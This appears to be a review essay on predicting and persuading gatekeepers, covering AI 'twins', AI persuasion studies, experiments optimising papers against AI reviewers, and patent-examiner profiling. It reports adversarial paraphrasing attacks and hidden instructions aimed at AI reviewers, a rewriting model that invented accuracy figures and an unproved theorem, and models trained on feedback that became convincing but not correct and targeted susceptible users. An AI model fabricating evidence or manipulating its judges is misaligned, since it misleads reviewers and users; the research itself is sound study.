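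*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys. AI "twins" built from each participant's data then predicted that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, with the tested questions removed from the data. Twins with both interviews and surveys got 72.8% right, compared with 60.4% for models given only demographic facts and 59.3% for always choosing the most common answer. The participants themselves gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the twins came fairly close to the practical limit.

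Better models may explain part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' results, but how closely the data matched the questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the tested questions and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten more. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins captured far more of people's particular views on government policy than on other subjects. Peng and colleagues' new studies ranged from luxury consumption to storytelling, and the earlier questionnaires contained less information about many of these subjects.

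Giving the models more information about participants did not improve predictions of choices made for real money. In five economic games, the twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for models given only demographic facts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. The twins tended to choose more like people who care only about earnings. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that twins behaved more like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory than like human decision-makers. A twin might therefore fail to predict that a tired examiner with a backlog will skip parts of an application and misapply the law.

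### Supreme Court justices and peer reviewers

Gatekeepers are unlikely to give applicants two-hour interviews, so a reviewer model has to rely on what they have published, and judges publish a great deal. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the past opinions of eleven US Supreme Court justices help language models predict the justices' decisions.

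A model first read each justice's earlier opinions and rated them on fourteen scales, such as whether the justice follows the text of a law or its purpose. The average ratings became the justice's profile. The model then received the facts of another case, a yes-or-no legal question and the profile, but not the justice's name. The test covered 110 cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent, and the model had to predict each writer's answer. Without a profile, it could not distinguish the two writers, so its accuracy was 50% by design. With a profile, accuracy averaged 61.7% across ten models, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71.2%. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the scale closest to party politics.

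These were decided cases, and the models seem to have memorized many of the outcomes. Without a profile, they gave the majority's answer 90.9% of the time. With one, they correctly predicted the answer of the justice who wrote the majority opinion 82.9% of the time, but the dissenter's only 40.6% of the time. Accuracy could be higher or lower for a lawyer preparing an undecided case. Memorized results pulled the models towards the wrong answer for dissenters, but a model that had memorized how the court split could also use the profile to infer which side the justice was on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate memory from reasoning and suggest tests with unfamiliar cases.

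*DRAssist* (2025) describes an older statistical method that predicted 83% of individual justices' votes without using the content of the case. It used the other eight justices' votes in the same case, which no advocate knows in advance. As with the annotators, colleagues' verdicts predicted the individual's very well.

A model with too little information about a person falls back on general assumptions about how such people decide, which may be wrong for professionals. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) used GPT-4o, now an old model, to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges and a group of law students had decided a case based on a real war crimes appeal. The model decided more like the students, sticking closely to the formal rules. A lawyer who rehearsed with it might spend too much time on precedent and too little on whatever else influences experienced judges.

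There is less evidence on predicting individual peer reviewers. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared review scores for 200 papers from each of two large AI conferences. One human reviewer's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average of the other reviewers' scores, so it explained about a quarter of the variation in that average. AI reviewers' scores agreed less well with the human scores. Personal taste could explain much of the disagreement among humans, but some of it must be noise, and measuring how much would require the same people to review the same papers twice.

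No one appears to have published a test of whether AI can predict a particular peer reviewer's verdict. Such a test would need many reviews known to be by the same person, which journals seldom release. Patent examiners would be easier to study because each signs many written decisions, and companies already sell profiles of them. Applicants who practise on an AI reviewer instead risk tailoring their work to the wrong preferences, since *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that human reviewers do not share AI reviewers' preference for AI-written papers.

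### What personalisation adds to persuasion

Most evidence on whether arguments persuade better when tailored to an individual comes from political arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, recruited 820 people in the United States for short online debates on questions such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

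Participants had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent after debating GPT-4 with access to their personal data than after debating a human without it. If the human would have succeeded half the time, GPT-4 would have succeeded about 64% of the time. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which means success about 55% of the time on the same assumption, but this increase could easily have been due to chance. Human debaters gained no reliable advantage from the data.

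The 81.7% figure combines the effect of debating an AI with the effect of personalisation. Dividing GPT-4's odds with personal data by its odds without it suggests that the data raised the odds by about 50%. That estimate is very uncertain, because each of the two conditions had only 150 debates. Later work has sometimes treated the combined effect as the effect of personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, does this with a nearly identical figure from the 2025 version of the study, and says there is a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role.

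*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much smaller effect from a much larger sample. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The study tested three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. The other two combined this information with demographic and political data, and used it either to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. On average, personalisation made the models 0.43 points more persuasive, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

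Other changes had larger effects than personalisation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved participants by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. This is a correlation and may not hold for every added claim, but at that rate personalisation had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims.

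Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a method similar to scoring drafts against a reviewer model. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies, and another model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised persuasion by 2.3 points for two open models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. Most of the benefit of such a process may therefore come from predicting what persuades people in general.

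The methods that made the AI more persuasive added more facts but also made its claims less accurate. Survey participants had little reason to check those claims. A patent examiner or safety assessor is more likely to check, and a single false claim could lead them to doubt the rest of the submission. Packing a document with facts may therefore work less well on reviewers than it did on the participants in this study, particularly when reviewers have time to read carefully.

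Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results, perhaps partly because messages differ in how well they fit their readers. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. A reviewer may likewise find a tailored submission more pleasant to read and still reject it.

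*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports this result from a field experiment, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, only 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Lasting effects matter less for approval than for politics, because the decision to allow a patent stands even if the examiner changes her mind a month later.

### From survey participants to gatekeepers

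Survey participants can change their opinions for any reason or none, but a patent examiner has to apply legal tests and justify a rejection in writing, and a safety assessor may have to defend an approval after an accident. Tailoring arguments to a reviewer's age or politics therefore probably achieves even less than it did in the experiments. However, professional criteria can make other tailoring more effective, because reviewers often state in a written rejection what would change their decision. For example, knowing that an examiner wants a comparison with a particular earlier patent is much more useful to an applicant than knowing which party the examiner votes for.

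Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to this situation when they gave the AI each participant's written reasons for their views, and the effect was still small. However, the AI without this information also talked with participants, for an average of seven turns, and could learn their objections from the conversation. A company that submits a long document and waits months for an answer cannot do that. It may gain more from knowing about the reviewer in advance than an AI in a live conversation does, but no experiment here measured how much.

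A small change in reviewers' opinions also changes more decisions in institutions with many borderline cases, so tailoring is worth most there. Suppose that reviewers' confidence in submissions is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that personalisation raises it by 0.43 points. About one decision in 230 would change from rejection to approval. If half of all submissions were within five points of the threshold, spread evenly on both sides of it, about one in 50 would change.

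Errors in prediction reduce these gains further. Suppose there are two types of reviewer. Compared with a general submission, one tailored to the right type has a chance of approval G points higher, and one tailored to the wrong type has a chance L points lower. If the applicant identifies the type correctly with probability p, the expected gain is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p is greater than L/(G + L). With p at 60% and both effects at 5 points, the applicant gains one point on average. If a wrong guess lowers the chance by 10 points, the applicant loses one point on average and would need to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. Zheng and colleagues' models averaged 61.7% accuracy on justices with long public records.

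Often an applicant can avoid this gamble by satisfying both types of reviewer. The forklift company can include its wet-floor trials whoever the assessor is, and an assessor who doesn't care about wet floors loses only a few minutes. Predicting what an individual reviewer wants becomes valuable when reviewers want incompatible things, when a page limit forces the applicant to choose, or when each additional test is expensive. If the wet-floor trials are expensive, an applicant who knows that this assessor never asks about them can save the cost of running 200.

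## Experiments on optimising texts for approval

An applicant can predict a reviewer's response by scoring a draft, then revise the draft and score it again. Researchers have studied the revision step mostly with scientific papers and AI reviewers, because many papers and their reviews are public and an AI reviewer, unlike a human, will score the same paper hundreds of times. The results also matter to real conferences, where AI already appears to write some reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. A commercial detector had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated.

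In these experiments, the research is supposed to stay the same while the text changes. Let x be the original paper, C(x) the set of all texts that report the same work, and s(x′) the score an AI reviewer gives to version x′. The author looks for the x′ in C(x) with the highest s(x′), averaged over runs because an AI reviewer often gives the same text different scores. A reviewer who judged only the research would score every text in C(x) alike, and one who also valued clear writing would score the clearer ones somewhat higher. Some authors have instead hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. Most conferences forbid this, but rewording the visible text breaks no conference rule.

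### Rewording the abstract

An experiment from June 2026 had an AI reviewer score 100 papers while changing only their abstracts. Forty were rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, 40 were rejected AI-written papers from Agents4Science (a conference with AI authors and reviewers), and 20 were medical papers from the journal Nature Communications. The reviewer was either Gemini 3 Flash or GPT 5.4 Mini, with instructions modelled on those of a conference or journal. In each of five steps, a language model wrote four new abstracts, and the reviewer scored the paper three times with each one. This made 60 reviews per paper, and the whole process took about five minutes and cost about $1.

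The researchers tried three ways of writing the new abstracts. One had to preserve the original meaning exactly, another started from a summary of the whole paper, and the third cut caveats and stressed the importance of the work. With the strongest version of the method, about 38% of the 80 rejected conference papers received significantly higher ratings. Their ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points on a ten-point scale with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. If the other papers' ratings stayed the same, the average gain over all 80 was between a third of a point and half a point.

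More than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected received significantly higher ratings after optimisation, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers. Low ratings have more room to rise, but the result is still a concern for editors who want to use AI to screen out the weakest submissions.

The AI reviewers' ratings of soundness and contribution rose more than their ratings of presentation, although the methods and results had not changed. The new abstracts were also no more fluent than the old ones. Clearer writing therefore does not explain the gains very well, though fluency was measured only by how predictable the wording was to an old language model, and a human reader might judge it differently.

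The method worked less often on the Nature Communications papers. Four of the 20 improved with Gemini and one with GPT. The journal had already accepted these papers, and they were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

An applicant seldom knows which model or instructions a reviewer will use. When the researchers tried the new abstracts on other models and with other instructions, fewer papers improved, but those that did gained about as much as before. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) had earlier found similar results with older models and a much larger search, which wrote eight abstracts at each of 32 steps and scored each one eight times. The papers originally scored 2.7, averaged over the scales of five conferences. The new abstracts raised this to between 4.2 and 4.5 with the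 reviewing model used in the search, and to between 3.2 and 3.8 with other models. Roughly a third to three-fifths of the gain carried over, so keeping the reviewing model secret would make this kind of tailoring less effective but would not prevent it.

Most of the improvement in Kaneko's search came from the reviewer's feedback. On ICLR's ten-point scale, the average score rose from 4.2 to as much as 6.4. Writing the same number of paraphrases without learning from the scores raised it only to 4.6. Three doctoral students compared 64 of the new abstracts with the originals and judged them about as faithful in meaning as ordinary paraphrases.

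A search like this can overestimate how much it has improved a text. Suppose an author writes 20 equally good abstracts and averages three AI reviewer scores for each, and the reviewer's scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.6. The best of the 20 averages will be about 0.65 points above the true score through luck. A fair test has to score the chosen version again with new reviews, and it also helps to know how much the scores of unedited papers change on a second reading.

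### Rewriting the whole paper

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let their system rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion. It could also rephrase the methods and the analysis of results as long as the facts stayed the same, but it could not change the data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. In each of up to eight rounds, the system read several AI reviews, listed the recurring complaints, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit to revise the text, and obtained new reviews. It kept a revision only if the reviews became more favourable overall.

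The average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of the papers gained at least one point. It probably helped that the papers started with middling scores and that, in the main experiment, the same model did both the editing and the reviewing. Kaneko found that AI reviewers tend to give somewhat higher scores to text written by the same model.

Authors can get part of this gain without any search. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite a complete paper once, using an AI review of it, for about 25 cents. They tested 60 papers with 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10.

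However, some of the rewrites also changed the content. Baumann and colleagues read five papers that had gained at least a point. The model had added a section of invented accuracy figures to one and a new theorem without a proof to another. Its instructions were to address every weakness and add missing content, which it could do only by making things up or by discussing the existing results at greater length. Part of the 0.45-point gain may therefore be due to false evidence.

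In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested cosmetic and dishonest editing separately on 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main language-technology conferences. In each of ten rounds, the model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and then made one edit in response. When the instructions allowed only superficial edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one.

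When they had the model review the papers again without any edits, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell. Superficial editing therefore moved the balance of rises minus falls from about −1 percentage point to +14, a real but small effect. The 36% figure alone would greatly overstate it, because more than a quarter of the papers scored higher without any edits.

Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues, without the requests for substantive changes, had no clear effect. About 31% of papers rose and 25% fell. Allowing the model to fabricate evidence did not help much either, with 36% rising and 28% falling. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments nobody had run and seldom altered the results. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that these additions may have made the papers inconsistent, and that the model's safety training may have kept it from inventing more. Both superficial and dishonest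 editing had larger effects on papers that had been rejected.

| Experiment | Text that could change | How the final version was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko | Abstract | Best score in a search of 32 steps | From 4.2 to as much as 6.4 out of 10 on ICLR's scale |
| June 2026 experiment | Abstract | Search of five steps | 38% of rejected conference papers rose significantly |
| Yang and colleagues | All prose, with the evidence fixed | Best version from up to eight rounds | 75.1% rose by at least a point; average gain 1.21 out of 10 |
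| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper | Single rewrite | Average gain 0.45 out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Whole paper, superficial edits only | Version after ten rounds | 36% rose and 22% fell |

In all five experiments, AI reviewers tended to score papers higher after rewording. The size of the effect varied, most likely because the experiments selected edits differently. Kaneko, and Yang and colleagues, used the scores to decide which versions to keep. Hatzel and colleagues checked that each edit was of a permitted type but not whether it raised the score, so edits that lowered it stayed in the paper. The models, rating scales and definitions of success also differed, so the results do not show that Yang and colleagues' method is twice as effective as the one that raised the scores of 38% of papers.

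The reviewer's consistency also affects how easily an author can optimise a paper. When Hatzel and colleagues ran Qwen three times on each unedited paper with the instructions used in this experiment, its scores differed for 79% of the papers. With such a reviewer, an author needs many reviews to find out whether an edit has helped. Newer models can be much steadier. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that running Claude Opus 5.5 again moved only one of 24 papers across the threshold, and that two GPT models repeated all 24 of their ratings. Steadier scores make an AI reviewer more useful to an editor but also easier to optimise against. The same paper found that verdicts changed between versions of a model, so tuning a paper to one version may help less with the next.

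### What AI reviewers reward

Yang and colleagues found that drawing attention to a paper's strengths reliably made AI reviews more favourable, while trying to argue away its weaknesses often made them less so. The most effective edits changed how the AI reviewer interpreted the work, for example by comparing it with different earlier research or adding analytical discussion. Polishing sentences and reformatting tables helped much less.

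AI reviewers also sometimes treated a discussion of a limitation as if it had removed the limitation. For the driverless forklift, two thoughtful paragraphs about wet floors would earn the company some of the credit it should get only for testing the brakes on a wet floor.

A confident tone can help too. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. They told it to keep the claims and evidence the same. Six AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the versions separately and consistently preferred the confident ones. Whether a version was written in the style of a native or non-native English speaker made much less difference, and the effect varied between models.

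The comparison doesn't show that an ordinary author would gain much by sounding more confident. The original papers had 1.5 hedging words, such as "may" or "appears", per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic writing. The reviewers may mainly have been penalising papers that hedged nearly everything. The results of Baumann and colleagues' experiment are consistent with this, because the rewritten papers scored higher even though they gained hedging words as well as emphatic ones.

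Exaggerating a paper's claims is riskier than stating them confidently. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies, AI reviewers on average gave lower scores to papers that overstated their claims. The paper argues that this average penalty does not show that a reviewer is hard to manipulate. An author can test 20 exaggerated abstracts and submit only the one that scores best, so it does not matter if 17 of them lower the score. Tests for gaming therefore need to include a search for the highest-scoring version, and Goodhart's law can apply even to an AI reviewer that penalises most bad behaviour.

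Repeated revision can also improve the research itself. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI system responded to reviews by searching the literature, writing code and running new experiments, as well as editing the text. The system's own AI reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revisions 6.53. A separate AI reviewer from Stanford scored them at 5.50 and 6.15. *AppliedScientist* treats the agreement between the two reviewers as evidence that quality really improved.

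That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kaneko's reworded abstracts also raised scores from models that were not used in the search. AI reviewers may agree because a paper has improved or because the same wording raises their scores. Both averages also use the best revision of each paper, which benefits from luck. To find out whether the revisions fixed the papers' problems or only presented the work better, someone would have to check the new experiments, or remove them and see how much of the gain remained.

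### How similar AI reviews are

A conference usually asks several people to review each paper because they notice different problems. If the reviewers all rely on similar models, a paper tailored to one reviewer will often suit the others too. Suppose a rewrite has a 40% chance of winning over each of three reviewers, and the paper needs all three. It succeeds about 6% of the time if their reactions are independent, but 40% of the time if they all paste the paper into the same model and always get the same answer.

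Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then comparing the lists. On a scale where identical reviews score 1, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and AI reviews averaged 0.882. The gap was larger when only the weaknesses and questions in the reviews were compared. The AI reviewers' scores also correlated with each other at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for human reviewers of the same 60 papers.

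AI reviews of different papers were also similar. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in actual ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. All the simulated reviews were generated with the same instructions, which partly explains the similarity. Among real ICLR reviews, whose writers presumably used many different instructions, the fully AI-generated ones were only slightly more alike than the rest.

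Two reviews can use similar words and still make different criticisms. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) therefore uses a language model to list the separate problems in each review and match them across reviews. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20%.

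At ICLR, the average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviewers raised slightly more problems each, but a third review added 5.46 new ones, down from 6.12. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%, though some of their writers may have used AI undetected. The detector also flags about 40% of human reviews that an AI has only polished.

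*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) studied reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. Replacing one human with one AI reviewer left the panel's criticisms almost as diverse, because the AI's criticisms overlapped little with those of the humans. An applicant who tailors a paper to AI reviewers would therefore gain much more from a panel with three of them than with one.

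Better design can make AI reviews less similar to one another. The AI system in *ScholarPeer* (2026) scored 0.31 on that paper's measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human reviewers and at most 0.25 for the other systems tested. Training on AI-written reviews may make them more similar. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained this way gave a narrower range of ratings and produced more similar reviews. As AI-written reviews become more common in public records, reviewer models built from those records may become better at predicting AI reviewers and worse at predicting people.

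### From AI reviewers to human judges

Researchers studied optimisation against human judges before most of the work on AI reviewers. In experiments from 2024, people judged language models' answers, and training reinforced whatever had earned their approval. The models became more convincing but not more correct. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 45 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If training changes how the model argues so that the judge accepts 48 right answers and 25 wrong ones, approval rises from 55% to 73%, although half the answers are still wrong.

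Other experiments that year found that models trained on users' feedback could learn to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. The company in the theoretical example does something similar when it uses an easier test for a reviewer it knows is lenient. The models' behaviour is also hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who checks 50 conversations at random has about a 36% chance of seeing none that involve a susceptible user.

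The later experiments on peer review mostly replaced the human judge with an AI one, and an obvious reason is the number of reviews needed. Kaneko's search required about 2,000 reviews of each paper. An author cannot get that many from a journal's reviewers, so anyone optimising a paper for a human reviewer has to rely on a model of that reviewer, which will make some prediction errors, or on a few rounds of real feedback.

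Tailoring to AI reviewers could still affect human decisions if editors or reviewers read the AI's output. The paper on the June 2026 experiment warns that inflated AI reviews could shift editorial recommendations from rejection towards acceptance. Observational evidence suggests that AI-assisted reviews already have some effect on acceptance. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an analysis of ICLR 2024 that compared similar papers with and without an AI-assisted review. Those with one were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. The analysis relied on inferring which reviews were AI-assisted, and the papers may have differed in ways it did not capture.

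Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned some papers and reviewers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) either to a rule that banned AI or to one that allowed limited help. Reviews under the permissive rule were 5.5 to 7% longer, but scores and final decisions were nearly the same. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, so AI use differed less between the two groups than it would have if everyone had complied. The experiment also did not test papers that authors had optimised for AI reviewers. If few authors had optimised their papers this way, giving reviewers access to AI would not have revealed the problem.

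An AI review's effect on a human reviewer's score probably depends on whether it is harsher or kinder than the reviewer's first impression. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an experiment in which people evaluating research projects lowered their scores more after seeing harsher scores from other evaluators than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. If reviewers respond to AI scores in the same way, a flattering AI review would help a paper less than a critical one would hurt it. Authors may then benefit more from preventing a bad AI review than from obtaining a very good one.

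None of the rewriting experiments had expert reviewers judge both the original and the optimised version of a paper. Kaneko's doctoral students checked whether the meaning had changed, but did not judge whether the paper should be accepted. Hatzel and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their edits would lead humans to accept more papers, and recommend that human reviewers assess both versions. Experts might notice that an expanded discussion contains no new evidence, or they might be annoyed by it. However, Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the quality of the writing influenced human reviewers.

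The direct test would need a fairly large number of reviews because human reviewers disagree so much. Suppose that human scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that rewriting adds 0.45 points, as it did with AI reviewers. Researchers would then need about 175 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far too many for a single paper, but a conference could spread them over a few hundred submissions. ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers in 2026.

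## Reviewer profiling at patent offices, courts and drug regulators

Patent examiners are the easiest reviewers to profile individually, because the USPTO publishes most application files 18 months after filing. Judges' decisions are public too, but their cases are harder to compare. Drug regulators have released much less, so AI tools for drug companies mostly target a division, a committee or a type of submission rather than individual reviewers.

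### What an examiner's profile contains

The basic figure is the allowance rate, the share of an examiner's finished cases that ended in a patent. Visitors to Patent Bots' *Patent Examiner Statistics* can look up an examiner's rate for the past three years by name. Weighted by number of cases, the rates average 77% with a standard deviation of 17 points. If the rates followed a bell curve, about one application in six would go to an examiner who allows fewer than 60% of cases.

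Other profiles are more detailed. One in IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* (2026) covers an examiner who had granted 294 of 584 resolved cases, or 50%. It also lists the usual time to a patent (four years and five months), figures for each legal ground of rejection, and an "interview lift" of 34 points. In an interview, the attorney and the examiner discuss the case. For one pending application, the profile listed a 50% chance of a patent, or 84% with an interview.

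The 84% is probably much too high. If the lift is the gap between cases with and without an interview, IP Author has added all of it to an average that already includes the interviewed cases. If half the cases involved an interview, the rate would be 67% with an interview and 33% without.

Even the 67% would not show what an interview does. Attorneys have reason to ask for one when they think agreement is close, and an examiner who is ready to allow a case may call to settle the final wording. Suppose an examiner has 50 strong cases, each with an 80% chance of success, and 50 weak ones with a 20% chance, and that interviews make no difference at all. If attorneys request interviews mostly in the strong cases, the figures could look like this:

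| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Allowed | Allowance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 40 | 10 | 34 | 68% |
| No interview | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |

The profile would report a lift of 36 points for something that has no effect.

Juristat's suggested prompt on interviews is more careful because it has the AI compare the examiner's interviewed cases with similar cases that had no interview. That helps, but no database records the attorney's private sense of how close a case is to agreement. The prompt also has the AI produce a 30-minute agenda, a list of issues to avoid, and three questions to test whether the examiner sees anything allowable in the application. These could help the attorney prepare even if the lift from interviews is not real.

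Profiles also cover appeals to the USPTO's appeal board, whose reversals show how often an examiner's rejections fail on review. In Barnes & Thornburg's *Why Your Patent Examiner Has No Reason to Allow*, an attorney describes running examiner analytics on every application and using the results to choose between an interview, another paid round of examination, a pre-appeal conference and a full appeal. In the attorney's chemistry cases, some examiners came to interviews without having looked at the proposed amendments, and complaints to supervisors never helped. The attorney had success by preparing for an appeal from the first reply, documenting unexpected experimental results and putting every argument in writing.

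In this one lawyer's experience, profiling a hostile examiner led to a fuller record rather than a more flattering one. However, reversal rates have the same weakness as interview rates. Applicants tend to appeal the rejections they consider most mistaken, and an examiner can withdraw a weak rejection before the board rules on it.

The more detailed a profile is, the more of it is likely to be noise. Juristat's *Examiners Who Procrastinate and How To Keep Them From Derailing Your Practice* lists examiners who become much easier or harder in the last three weeks of a quarter, so that attorneys can time their replies. Examiners need only 25 office actions from those weeks to be included. Suppose 5,000 examiners each have a 30% success rate all year. In a sample of 25 actions each, a few would seem 30 points easier by chance, and they would appear at the top of a list of the most extreme examiners.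 Juristat could check for this by testing whether the same examiners stand out the following year.

### How far examiners differ

An examiner's allowance rate depends on both the examiner and the kind of applications they receive. Borella (2024), a patent attorney, used Juristat's data to look for examiners whose rates were unusually low even compared with those of their immediate colleagues. Twenty-four examiners had examined more than 100 applications, allowed fewer than 10% of them, and had an allowance rate more than 25 percentage points below the average of their art unit, the group of examiners who handle one area of technology. They allowed 6.4% of applications on average, compared with about 53% in their art units and 73% across the office. Two-thirds had been examiners for ten years or more.

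Luck cannot explain this, because an examiner with 200 cases and a true allowance rate of 53% would expect to allow 106 and would practically never allow fewer than 20. Subject matter may explain part of it, as Borella acknowledges. Twenty-one of the 24 worked in the technology centre that handles most business-method applications. About 70% of their recent office actions rejected claims as ineligible, meaning that the law does not allow patents on that kind of idea, even if it is new. The appeal board upheld 97% of such rejections from that centre in 2022, so some of these examiners may have been getting the applications least likely to be eligible.

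A fairer comparison uses similar applications. The current version of *A Locally Robust Semiparametric Approach to Examiner IV Designs* (2024) analyses 12,919 applications that 77 examiners handled in one art unit, which covers optics and eye examination. The average grant rate was 71%. The paper adjusts for detailed technology classes, filing dates, words in the title and facts about the applicant. Its estimates imply that the examiner's identity typically raised or lowered the chance of a patent by about 14 percentage points.

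That is a large effect for any single applicant, but differences between examiners account for only about a tenth of the variation in whether applications are granted. The figure may be higher than in other units, since this unit was chosen partly because its examiners differed enough to study.

Examiners differ partly because of their experience and specialisation. Research that Jang and colleagues cite found that more experienced examiners grant more patents and cite fewer earlier documents. Righi and Simcoe (2019) found in *Patent examiner specialization* that more specialised examiners grant fewer patents. An attorney who knows only that an examiner is a veteran specialist therefore cannot tell whether that examiner is more or less likely than others to grant a patent, and needs the examiner's record.

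Simulated examiners are weakest on the issues applicants would most like to predict. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, disagreements were concentrated on obviousness, which matches what lawyers say about real examiners. The simulation had no separate stage for eligibility. The appeal board's decision involved eligibility in 29 of the 100 cases, and the simulated examiners raised it in one. They missed it in all 17 such cases from the technology centre where 21 of Borella's 24 examiners worked.

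Examiners also differ in how they react to wording. Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026), in *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, counted uses of 135 promotional adjectives in 2.7 million US applications filed between 2010 and 2023. Among otherwise similar applications, the fifth with the fewest such words had a grant rate 5.5 percentage points higher than the fifth with the most. Promotional wording went with fewer grants in seven of eight fields of technology and slightly more in the eighth, electricity. Experienced examiners tolerated it better than novices did, and men better than women.

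Applications with more promotional words combined technologies in slightly more unusual ways, and those that became patents attracted more citations, so the penalty does not seem to come from applicants exaggerating to cover weak inventions. Research funders appear to react the opposite way. An earlier study that Zhao and colleagues cite linked promotional words in grant proposals to as much as double the chance of funding. An AI that learned to write from successful grant proposals would therefore give patent applicants bad advice. Because the patent study is observational, deleting promotional words might gain an applicant less than 5.5 points. But deleting them takes almost no effort, and outside electricity an applicant can do it without knowing who the examiner is.

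Profiles go out of date when the office changes its policy. The Barnes & Thornburg attorney argues that examiners have reason to reject applications because quality auditors look mainly for patents the office should not have granted. Jang and colleagues tested a similar effect by telling their simulated examiners about supervisors, audits and career consequences. The share of favourable decisions fell by 13 to 21 percentage points among the moderate examiners and by only 3 to 7 points among the very strict and very lenient ones.

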